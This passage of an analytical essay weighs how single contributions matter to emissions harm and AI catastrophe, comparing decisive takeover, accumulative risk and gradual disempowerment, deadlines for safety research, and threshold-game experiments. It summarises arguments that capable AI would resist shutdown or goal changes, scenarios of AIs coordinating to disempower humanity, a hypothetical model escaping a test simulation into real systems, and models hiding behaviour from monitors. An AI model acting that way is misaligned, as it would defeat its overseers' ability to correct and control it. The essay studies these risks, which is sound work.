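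Venkatesh doesn't think that pre-emption cancels everything. Many emissions don't require a permit, some fossil fuel may stay in the ground, and emitting more slowly may reduce the harm. He concludes that saving a tonne probably lowers total emissions by less than a tonne. If other people emit a fraction r of whatever you save, the expected benefit of saving a tonne is

(1 − r) × the expected harm of one tonne

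If r is 40 percent, giving up Broome's drive, which does $1 of harm, prevents 60 cents of harm. Under a cap that never changes and covers all emissions, r is 100 percent and giving up the drive prevents no harm. If the government responds to falling demand by issuing fewer permits, r falls below 100 percent.

Estimating r requires evidence about fuel markets and climate policy, and better knowledge of tipping points wouldn't help. The value of r also affects which actions are worth taking. Venkatesh mentions environmentalists who buy permits and never use them. Under a strict cap, each unused permit lowers total emissions by a full tonne, while giving up a tonne's worth of electricity doesn't reduce them at all.

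## Whether AI catastrophe is one event or a range of losses

Climate damage has many thresholds in unknown places, so the expected harm from one more tonne of emissions follows a nearly smooth curve. People who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI often describe something closer to Kagan's lake, with a single threshold that can't be uncrossed. If there is only one threshold, nobody can work out the expected harm of a contribution by averaging over many thresholds. Others expect many smaller losses that weaken society, or that leave people with less and less influence over it.

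### One loss and no second try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that sufficiently capable AI systems would develop goals that conflict with ours. They think a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at everything, would win that conflict easily. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives the reasoning in more detail:

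1. An AI that can carry out long and difficult plans has to keep working towards a result when something gets in its way.
2. People who try to switch it off or change its goal are also in its way, so a capable enough AI would act to stop them.
3. Developers train AI systems by shaping their behaviour, and they can't reliably choose or check the goals that result.
4. Many of the problems don't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so developers would first meet them in a system that could kill everyone.

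MIRI says avoiding AI catastrophe requires success on the "first critical try". Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments soon take aggressive action.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) uses older disasters to explain what it means to have one try. In 1982, engineers sent new battery software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars. They had built a working way to fix mistakes from Earth, but the new software accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive a correction.

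Another of his examples is the fall of France in 1940. French soldiers could lose many fights without France being defeated, and German battalions crossed the border one after another. But by the time the French learned where the attack was coming from, they couldn't rebuild their fortifications to meet it. A process can therefore be gradual throughout and still end in an irreversible loss, so the case for AI catastrophe as a single event doesn't require AI to become dangerous overnight.

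Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) accepts that nobody learns from an existential failure, but points out that people can learn from smaller ones, for example by catching an AI that tries to take over and fails. People also get some difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in similar enough conditions. Commenters on *Irretrievability* quote the researcher Paul Christiano, who expects developers to learn a lot about controlling AI through trial and error. Others reply that Yudkowsky doesn't deny this, and that the question is whether developers will learn enough.

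The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of what developers learn from weak systems will still apply to a system that could kill everyone. Even if there is only one critical try, each lesson that still applies makes success more likely.

Carlsmith also explains that a takeover need not be the work of one AI. He describes four situations in which AI systems would be able to disempower all of humanity:

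- One AI could do it alone.
- Several AIs could do it by coordinating, and they are able to coordinate.
- Many AIs would do it without coordinating if they all sought power within a short period.
- Many AIs would do it without coordinating even if they sought power at different times over a long period.

The last is easier to avoid than the third because people have more time to notice and correct each attempt. It is also the least like a single event, since stopping one of these AIs removes one contribution out of many.

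### Gradual erosion and a final trigger

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, who reserves the word "catastrophe" for one decisive moment rather than several setbacks that add up to something terrible. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

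The causes also differ. In the decisive case, one superintelligence gains resources, uses them to become more capable, and extends its control to every system people depend on. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each do limited damage in one area. The damage spreads to connected areas, and disruptions make each other worse while society gradually loses its ability to correct them.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake images and propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals can break into household devices. Surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, distrust prevents governments from working together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

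Her account therefore combines continuous and threshold-shaped harm, with resilience declining gradually before a sudden collapse. She compares AI's smaller harms to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor by itself. That comparison fits the gradual decline better than the collapse, because climate damage occurs without one final trigger.

A simple model shows what a small harm adds in such a mixture. In the model, society collapses in any year when a shock exceeds society's resilience. At a resilience of 10, the annual risk of collapse is 0.1 percent, and each lost point of resilience doubles it. The last column gives the effect of an AI harm that lowers resilience by a thousandth of a point.

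| Resilience | Annual risk of collapse | Annual risk added by the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7 in a million |
| 7 | 0.8% | 5.5 in a million |
| 4 | 6.4% | 44 in a million |

The same harm adds 64 times as much risk in the bottom row as in the top one. With accumulative harm of this kind, later contributions do more damage than earlier ones. The risk rises continuously, although the collapse itself would be abrupt.

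Earlier harms can be pivotal too, if society would have survived the blackouts with slightly more trust in its institutions.

### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss that might never have a triggering event. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. For example, a government that relies on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to educate them. If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens.

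Competition would drive the change, without any AI having to plan a takeover. Companies that keep people in charge of every decision would lose business to companies that don't, and the winners could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while losing influence over what the economy produces and where society is heading. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think even relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential, although living standards might never fall below today's.

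Someone who counts only whether humanity survives would miss losses like these. Suppose relative disempowerment would lose 40 percent of the value of a good future, and extinction would lose all of it. A policy that made relative disempowerment three percentage points less likely, and a good future three points more likely, would then save 1.2 percent of that value. That is more than the 1 percent saved by shifting one point from extinction to a good future.

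*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists several other accumulative risks, including concentration of power, mass unemployment and the erosion of people's ability to know what is true. Each could get much worse without becoming total.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual catastrophe leave out resistance. He criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including feedback that makes the risks worse but none that limits them. In his view, protest, political conflict and differences between countries could slow, reverse or redirect the process.

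This is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and she argues that society becomes less able to correct itself as the damage builds up. Kulveit and colleagues also consider whether people would notice and resist, and reply that companies' growing economic power would influence the governments and culture that people would need in order to resist.

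Jedlička's objection still affects how much difference one contribution makes. If people respond to visible harm, they may offset part of each contribution's effect, much as other emitters can offset part of the emissions someone avoids by not driving. A harm that alarmed people early enough might even make a later catastrophe less likely.

### Routes to survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from two claims: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that they will destroy humanity if they do. At least one of these claims has to be false if we are to survive. They describe four ways this could happen:

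- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- In the alignment story, powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable any systems that have the goal of destroying us.

They compare these four layers to slices of Swiss cheese, since each can fail. Humanity survives if at least one layer works, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of failing when the ones before it have failed, the risk of destruction is 6.25 percent. Raising the chance that alignment works by 0.1 percentage points then lowers that risk by 0.0125 percentage points. If the other three layers each had a 90 percent chance of failing, the same improvement would lower the risk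 by about 0.073 percentage points.

In this model, the outcome is all or nothing, but every improvement to any layer lowers the risk a little. Improving one layer also lowers the risk more when the others are likely to fail.

The line Cappelen and colleagues draw between survival and destruction is partly a matter of definition. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. They don't count AI systems taking political control if people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives. By this definition, much of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment would probably count as survival.

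In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh objects that this leaves out futures in which people survive with very low wellbeing. She also thinks that Cappelen and colleagues assume a decisive catastrophe. If scientific progress stalled, superintelligence might never be built, but widespread use of weaker AI could still make institutions fragile, so the stall would not guarantee survival.

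Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Banks reduced their cash reserves over decades, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so early problems didn't lead to stricter regulation. Cappelen and colleagues hope that an accident might persuade the world to ban dangerous AI research. Vredenburgh thinks this is less likely for accumulative risks, because a weakened system can keep absorbing shocks until it is close to collapse.

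In their published reply, Cappelen and colleagues point out that the distinctions can combine in different ways. For example, AI systems might gather power slowly and then kill everyone at once, or a sudden nuclear war might leave the survivors in lasting misery. They also say that a scenario in which weaker AI systems caused extinction over hundreds of years would not count as a technical plateau.

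They doubt that very low wellbeing is a likely outcome. They question whether competition with AI systems for resources would stop once it had pushed people down to bare subsistence. If they are right, outcomes may cluster near complete success and complete failure, even if every level in between is possible.

Their reply also suggests that the number of AI systems could determine whether the loss is total or partial. Suppose each superintelligence has a 30 percent chance of being aligned with human values. If there is only one, humanity has a 30 percent chance of keeping everything and a 70 percent chance of losing everything. If there are many, about 30 percent will be aligned, and if they bargain with each other, humanity will keep roughly 30 percent of the available resources.

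The expected share is 30 percent in both cases, and it rises to 31 percent in both if the chance of alignment does. Cappelen and colleagues note that a risk-averse person would prefer the certain share. But they warn that the AI systems might fight instead of bargaining, or the hostile ones might easily destroy humanity despite the others.

### A cheap lawyer and a dangerous model

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives two examples of people who add to a risk they care about. In one, a man can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. He believes that paying for such AI systems gradually disempowers humanity, but his own purchase adds only a little to that effect.

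In the second, a developer has to decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far. She thinks models above some size will threaten humanity's existence, but she doesn't know what that size is. She gives this model a 1 percent chance of exceeding it.

The client's purchase is one of a great many small contributions. Suppose 100 million such purchases would raise the risk of permanent disempowerment by one percentage point, with each adding the same amount, 1 in 10 billion. If disempowerment were as bad as the death of all eight billion people alive, the expected harm from each purchase would be equivalent to 0.8 deaths. With these made-up figures, that harm would far outweigh the $9,900 saved.

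The developer's model is a single large contribution towards an unknown threshold. It causes the catastrophe if the threshold lies between the size of the largest earlier model and the size of hers. On the same assumption about the stakes, a 1 percent risk of catastrophe is as bad as 80 million deaths.

The developer's act is 100 million times as risky as the client's, but the risk can rise gradually in both cases. If the size at which models become dangerous is equally likely to fall anywhere between the size of the largest earlier model and that of the developer's, a model halfway between the two would carry half the risk. The examples differ more in how much one person contributes than in whether the risk is gradual.

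AI Impacts uses the example of a developer and her client to show why people might go ahead with a project despite the risk. If the developer values humanity's future ten times as much as her career, a 1 percent risk to that future matters to her as much as a tenth of her career. Cancelling the project could easily harm her career by more than that. She and the client may also expect someone else to go ahead if they refuse. If they are right, pre-emption lowers the expected effect of their choice, as it does for the scientist offered a job in chemical weapons research.

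Vredenburgh points out that many small choices can make even a decisive catastrophe more likely. This is a problem for the precautionary principle, which she describes as a rule against policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Suppose the rule forbids any choice with more than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. It would permit a thousand new AI systems that each carry a separate 0.01 percent risk, although together they have about a 9.5 percent chance of causing extinction. Comparing choices by expected value avoids this problem because it includes every small increase in risk, even those below the limit.

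### Small changes in the chance of survival

Survival is all or nothing, but its probability can change gradually. Someone who doesn't know how much safety work is enough should think that one more contribution makes survival slightly more likely, as with the common fund in Brown and Kroll's experiment.

A common way to model this is the logistic curve:

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of survival and x is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). When x is zero, survival has a 50 percent chance. As x rises, p approaches 100 percent without ever reaching it. The slope of the curve is p(1 − p), so a small increase d in the log-odds raises the chance of survival by about

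d × p × (1 − p)

The table shows what a contribution adds if it raises the log-odds by 0.0001.

| Chance of survival | Added by the contribution |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000001 |
| 10% | 0.000009 |
| 50% | 0.000025 |
| 90% | 0.000009 |
| 99% | 0.000001 |

A contribution that shifts the log-odds of survival by a small, fixed amount raises the probability of survival about 25 times as much when that probability is 50 percent as when it is 1 percent. A pessimist who gives humanity a 10 percent chance of survival and an optimist who gives it 90 percent should value the contribution equally if they agree on how much it shifts the log-odds.

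A large effort could also be worthwhile even when the chance of survival is low. About 46,000 contributions of this size would raise the chance from 1 to 50 percent, each adding about 0.00001 on average, roughly ten times as much as the first one alone. The early contributions add less, but they move the total to a steeper part of the curve, where later ones add more.

The logistic curve is consistent with the formula for a single step. At 50 percent, an increase of 0.000025 means the contribution has a 1 in 40,000 chance of being pivotal. The curve represents the uncertainty of someone whose estimate of the gap has a single peak and a standard deviation of about 18,000 such contributions.

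People who worry about a single takeover also treat its probability as a matter of degree. One commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* thinks that having three years to work on nearly human-level AI before it became superintelligent would make a takeover a third as likely. Presumably a somewhat shorter period would help somewhat less.

The exact figures depend on which curve is used, and there is no evidence that safety work moves the log-odds by the same amount at every level. If the gap were equally likely to be anywhere within a range of 40,000 contributions, each contribution in that range would add 0.000025 to the probability of survival, even when that probability was 1 percent. Under the logistic curve, a contribution adds less at the extremes because the curve gives very large and very small gaps a lower probability than medium ones.

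A 50 percent chance of survival can also be an average of two very different possibilities. Suppose someone thinks controlling AI is equally likely to turn out easy, with a 99.3 percent chance of survival, or nearly hopeless, with a 0.7 percent chance. His overall estimate is 50 percent, but raising the log-odds by 0.0001 in both cases adds only about 0.0000007 to it, nearly 40 times less than the table gives for 50 percent. This is like the town below a dam, where another sandbag hardly matters whether the dam holds or breaks. To estimate what a contribution adds, he has to know how likely the middling cases are, which he can't work out from his overall chance of survival.

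### Evidence for each picture

The case for a decisive catastrophe would be stronger if one AI system became far more capable than all others combined, if dangerous behaviour appeared only in the most capable systems, or if safeguards that worked on weaker systems suddenly failed on stronger ones.

Evidence for gradual disempowerment would appear in slower trends. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century and consumer spending is steady at around 70 percent. A lasting fall in these shares as AI spread would suggest that the economy was coming to depend less on people. For accumulative risk, Vredenburgh suggests measuring how well institutions would cope with sudden shocks, as central banks do when they test commercial banks.

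The absence of a visible crisis is weak evidence against accumulative risk. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms from repeated everyday use may be harder to see than a single catastrophe. But this makes the accumulative hypothesis hard to test. If its supporters would expect a calm period as readily as a troubled one, neither is strong evidence for it.

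A serious but limited incident would also be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer tests an AI model's hacking skills in what is meant to be a simulation, but a configuration mistake connects the model to the internet. It breaks into a real company's systems, and the company repairs the damage within days.

Both sides could expect a contained break-in like this. Carlsmith thinks developers can learn from failures that don't kill everyone, and Yudkowsky accepts that a project may recover from many errors before a fatal one. Kasirzadeh could count such break-ins among the small disruptions that weaken society, although one contained incident would weaken it very little. If someone gives the accumulative and decisive hypotheses equal odds, and thinks such an incident is 95 percent likely under the accumulative hypothesis and 90 percent likely under the decisive one, seeing one should raise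 their confidence in the accumulative hypothesis only from 50 to about 51 percent.

A series of incidents could be more informative. If developers corrected this kind of behaviour and the corrections still worked in much more capable models, that would be limited evidence against MIRI's claim that the important problems appear only when it is too late, because the claim is about systems powerful enough to defeat us. If incidents became more frequent and took longer to repair, that would favour the accumulative hypothesis. Fewer incidents would be harder to interpret, because models could be either behaving better or hiding their behaviour better.

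## Harms that accumulate and tasks with a deadline

Someone can know exactly how harm depends on the number of contributions without knowing whether a contribution next year would do as much good as one today. Yudkowsky and Soares think safety work has to succeed before anyone builds a superintelligence. A person who expects gradual disempowerment may think useful work could go on for decades.

A stock harm depends on the accumulated total, so the date of a contribution matters little. The date matters a great deal when there is a deadline, after which contributions no longer help. A task can depend on a total and also have a deadline. If a river floods on Friday, a sandbag laid on Monday is as good as one laid on Thursday, but one laid on Saturday is useless.

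### The same tonne ten years later

Warming from carbon dioxide is close to a pure stock harm, because it depends almost entirely on total emissions. Avoiding a tonne in 2026 therefore lowers eventual warming by about as much as avoiding one in 2036, but it also prevents ten more years of that warming. If a tonne does equal harm in each of 300 years, those ten years account for about 3 percent of its total harm.

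Waiting still does harm. Someone who emits five tonnes a year and puts off changing his habits until 2036 emits 50 tonnes in the meantime, and each tonne does its full harm. His delay does harm by adding these emissions, while each tonne he cuts later still prevents nearly as much harm as a tonne cut now.

Carbon budgets, however, can give the impression that there is a date after which it is too late. A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit before warming reaches some target. With warming at about 1.35°C, a target of 1.5°C leaves 0.15°C. On the IPCC's best estimate of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, and ignoring other greenhouse gases, that is roughly 330 gigatonnes, or about eight years of current emissions, including those from clearing land.

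But damage rises smoothly past the point where the budget runs out. If damage rises with the square of warming, the same small amount of extra warming does 1.3 percent more harm per year at 1.51°C than at 1.49°C. The first tonne over the budget therefore does only very slightly more harm than the last tonne within it. The size of the budget is also uncertain. The same 0.15°C allows about 240 gigatonnes at one end of the IPCC's likely range for the slope and about 560 at the other.

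A target could still create a real jump in harm if people's behaviour depended on it, for example if governments abandoned a treaty once they had missed its goal. The jump would come from the treaty, and governments could prevent it by agreeing on a new goal.

### When a tipping point sets a deadline

Suppose that an ice sheet will collapse if warming passes 1.6°C, and that the world is on course to reach that level in the early 2040s and peak at 1.9°C. Emissions cuts large enough to keep the peak at 1.5°C would save the ice sheet, but only if the world makes them before warming passes the threshold. After that, equally large cuts would still prevent other damage but would probably be too late for the ice sheet, unless warming fell back quickly. Governments acting together therefore face a deadline, though they may not know when it is.

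By contrast, a tonne of carbon dioxide that one person avoids can save the ice sheet only if warming peaks almost exactly at the threshold, and in that case avoiding it in 2036 would work as well as avoiding it in 2026. That person's only deadline is the date of peak warming, which comes roughly when the world's net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero.

### The chance of finishing in time

A project to prevent a one-off catastrophe has to be finished before the deadline, and it also has to be pivotal. The chance that two things are both true is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. If B is the value of preventing the catastrophe, the expected effect of the project is

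B × P(finished in time) × P(pivotal, given that it is finished in time)

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that the deadline arrives, if it hasn't already. The chance that it doesn't arrive during a five-year project is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If B is 1,000,000 and the project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being pivotal when finished in time, its expected effect is 5.9, compared with 10 if it were certain to finish in time. The table gives the chance of finishing in time for other projects and other yearly chances.

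| Length of project | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 2 years | 90% | 81% | 64% | 49% |
| 5 years | 77% | 59% | 33% | 17% |
| 10 years | 60% | 35% | 11% | 3% |

If the deadline has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, there is a 41 percent chance that it arrives before a five-year project is finished, even though the average wait is ten years.

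Long projects lose more of their expected value than short ones. At an annual risk of 10 percent, someone who does five one-year projects in a row can expect to finish 3.7 of them in time. To match that, a single five-year project has to be worth 6.2 times as much as a one-year project, or nearly 12 times as much at an annual risk of 30 percent. If a long project produces useful results along the way, the formula applies to each result separately, and the disadvantage shrinks.

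Uncertainty about the yearly chance that the deadline arrives makes long projects look slightly better. If that chance is equally likely to be 2 percent or 18 percent, the average is still 10 percent, but a five-year project has a 64 percent chance of finishing in time. Most of that 64 percent comes from the 2 percent case. If five years pass and the deadline has not arrived, the probability that the lower figure is right rises to about 71 percent.

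### Work that keeps its value

Safety research can accumulate before a deadline, as sandbags do before a flood. A method for detecting deception in AI models can still be useful years after its discovery, and other researchers can build on it. But some research goes out of date when developers change how they build models, which seems to be a reason to wait.

If the yearly chance of the deadline is constant, the fact that research goes out of date is no reason to delay it. Suppose research loses a fifth of its remaining usefulness each year, and the deadline has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year. On average, the research will have kept about a third of its value by the time it is needed. This is true whether it is finished this year or next, because the expected wait from either date is equally long. Waiting a year therefore gains nothing and carries a 10 percent risk of being too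 late. Waiting can be worthwhile if the deadline is unlikely to come soon but likely to come later, because research done now would mostly be out of date before anyone needed it.

Toby Ord argued in a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, that we are nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may find that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

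Ord thought other kinds of work were worth more if done early. These include finding out which risks to work on, gaining skills and influence, and recruiting others. An hour spent building a movement, for example, could produce a hundred hours of work later. He was less sure about serial depth, the need to finish one stage of research before starting the next. A long enough chain of stages has to begin early, because adding people at the end can't replace the missing years.

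His advice depended on having time. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040. If research is worth ten times as much in ten years, waiting is better only if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the deadline won't arrive first. If the chance of the deadline arriving is the same every year, that yearly chance must be below about 21 percent. The same discount applies to recruiting. If the hundred hours come ten years later, they are worth 35 hours at a yearly chance of 10 percent, and about 3 hours at 30 percent.

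In a postscript, Ord added an argument from Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing some direct research early. If the field is growing, fewer people will have worked on the problem by an early deadline than by a late one, so one more person's work may matter more. Suppose others do 1,000 researcher-years of work this year and 20 percent more each year after that. They will have done about 7,400 in total if the deadline is five years away, and about 187,000 if it is twenty years away. If the effect of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to that total, it is about 25 times as large with the early deadline. Even if the early deadline has only a 10 percent chance and the later one has 90 percent, the early one accounts for about 74 percent of the expected value of working now.

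Cotton-Barratt's argument for giving weight to an early deadline works only if that deadline leaves a reasonable chance of survival. On the logistic curve, extra work adds little when the chance is very low, and it might still be very low after five years of research. Someone who believes it would be should give the early deadline less weight than the argument suggests.

### How quickly the deadline may be approaching

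Recent evidence suggests that AI is advancing much faster than the experts in Ord's survey expected. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software-based tasks, or growing roughly tenfold in a year.

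METR also studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

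This evidence shows how sensitive the 59 percent figure is to the pace of AI progress, though it doesn't directly estimate the deadline, which depends on how capable an AI has to be before safety work comes too late. If the risk was 10 percent a year at the old pace, and it depends on how far capabilities advance rather than on how much time passes, a five-year project has a 50 percent chance of finishing in time at 1.3 times the old pace, 35 percent at twice the pace, and 21 percent at three times.

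AI could speed up safety research as well. If it doubled the speed of both safety and capabilities research, the five-year project would take two and a half years and its chance of finishing in time would return to 59 percent. The pace of safety research relative to capabilities therefore matters more than either pace alone. Work that has to wait for people, such as passing a law or training a new researcher, may not speed up much.

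Forecasters also disagree about which event would be the deadline. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he did before. He is less sure that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power could slow it. Someone who thinks safety work becomes useless at full automation should therefore move the deadline earlier by more than someone who thinks this happens at superintelligence.

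No one can identify the date from this evidence. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that we should plan for a wide range of dates, and that this matters even more for how a community divides its work than for one person's choice. A community can put some people on projects that will finish within a year and others on projects that will help only if there is a decade left.

### Checkpoints in place of a deadline

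AI companies could also try to control when the deadline comes. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where to set it, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

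The suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

A perplexity limit, like a carbon budget, is an agreed line on a continuous scale, and a model just below it is not much safer than one just above it. But developers can use the limit to decide when to stop without knowing which level is dangerous. If all developers stopped for two years of a five-year safety project, and the deadline couldn't arrive during the pause, the project's chance of finishing in time would rise from 59 to 73 percent. The pause would come too late if the limit were already above the dangerous level.

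The limits would also change what safety work achieves. If developers really waited until monitoring was good enough, another researcher working on monitoring would mostly shorten the wait. That might still prevent a catastrophe, because a shorter wait gives companies less reason to break the agreement.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and does not reflect what the model gains from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3 models.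 GPT-4.5 had the lower loss but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability scale, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models depart from what people intend.

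Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence on how much the first problem matters. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52 percent of the pace of the best such models (range 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov doubts we can assume the same of the leading companies, but if it were true of them, a permanent cap on perplexity would roughly halve the pace of progress. A five-year project would then have about a 76 percent chance of finishing in time (range 67 to 83 percent), again assuming that the risk depends on how far capabilities advance.

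The benefit could disappear when the limit is lifted. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods while they waited. If companies applied those methods all at once afterwards, capabilities could return to nearly the original trend. Suppose developers stopped for two years and had fully caught up with that trend by the fifth year. A five-year project would again have only a 59 percent chance of finishing in time. A two-year project done during the pause would be certain to finish, compared with an 81 percent chance without the pause. A temporary limit therefore helps most with work that people can complete while it lasts.

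Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because the extra time may be worth more than the faster progress later. They would also prefer to restrict the build-up of unused training methods and to have a third party judge whether companies comply.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Even if all progress stopped for those two weeks, the five-year project's chance would rise only from 59.0 to 59.3 percent. The wait could still give staff time to find a serious fault in the new model, but it ends on a fixed day, whereas Altman and Brockman's limits would hold until developers had shown that their safeguards worked.

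That makes the test at each checkpoint very important. Kaplan would track models' overall capability after training, how much they speed up AI research, and how well they can evade monitoring. If a model could hide what it was doing, developers might conclude that their monitoring was good enough and raise the limit when they should have kept it.

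## How people behave when a threshold is unknown

The chance that one contribution is pivotal depends on how much other people contribute, which depends partly on where they think the threshold is. Economists study this with games in which group members lose money unless together they pay enough into a common fund. The players are mostly students, and they keep whatever money they have left at the end.

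### A known target

Many of these games follow a design by Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six students started with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they could pay €0, €2 or €4 into the fund. They knew the target was €120, half their combined money. If they missed it, they had a fixed chance of losing everything they had left. When that chance was 90 percent, five of ten groups reached the target. One of ten did at 50 percent, and none did at 10 percent.

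A player who pays a fair share keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep an average of €4 when the risk of loss is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. Paying a fair share to reach the target therefore left players better off only at the 90 percent risk, and half the groups still failed there. In later versions, players can propose a group total before they pay, and nearly every group then reaches a target of this size.

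### Why a known threshold makes everyone pivotal

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had people play a game in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on up to 20 chips, of which the first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Every chip bought earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15 from a separate endowment of €20.

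Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players buy 15 each. The tenth player can complete the target with 15 chips, which cost him €6, earn him €0.75 and save him €15. Every player is in this position. But if a player expects the others to buy nothing, he should buy nothing too, so the group can settle into either everyone buying 15 or everyone buying nothing. They all prefer the first outcome and only have to trust each other to choose it. Barrett argues that when the threshold is known, the threat of catastrophe can enforce an agreement by itself.

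Suppose instead that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the risk of loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Every chip also earns each player €0.05, so the buyer gets back €0.20 on a chip that costs €1. The ten players together get back €2, so the group does best if it buys all 200 chips. But each player saves money by leaving the expensive chips to others, and if they all do that, the group never gets past 100.

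Barrett and Dannenberg ran ten groups under each of four conditions. Players first proposed a group total and pledged their own amounts, but neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding.

| What the players knew | Average chips bought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss |
| Threshold 150, loss €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 avoided it |
| Threshold 100 to 200, loss €15 | 77 | 9 had no chance, 1 had a 7% chance |
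| Threshold 100 to 200, loss €10 to €20 | 80 | 7 had no chance, 3 had chances of 9%, 14% and 20% |

Players did no worse when they didn't know the size of the loss, because they could use the average loss and still see that their own contribution could decide the outcome. They did far worse when they didn't know the threshold (third row), proposing 166 chips on average and pledging 158 between them, but buying only 77. The two failures in the top row each came from one player who bought far fewer chips than he had pledged.

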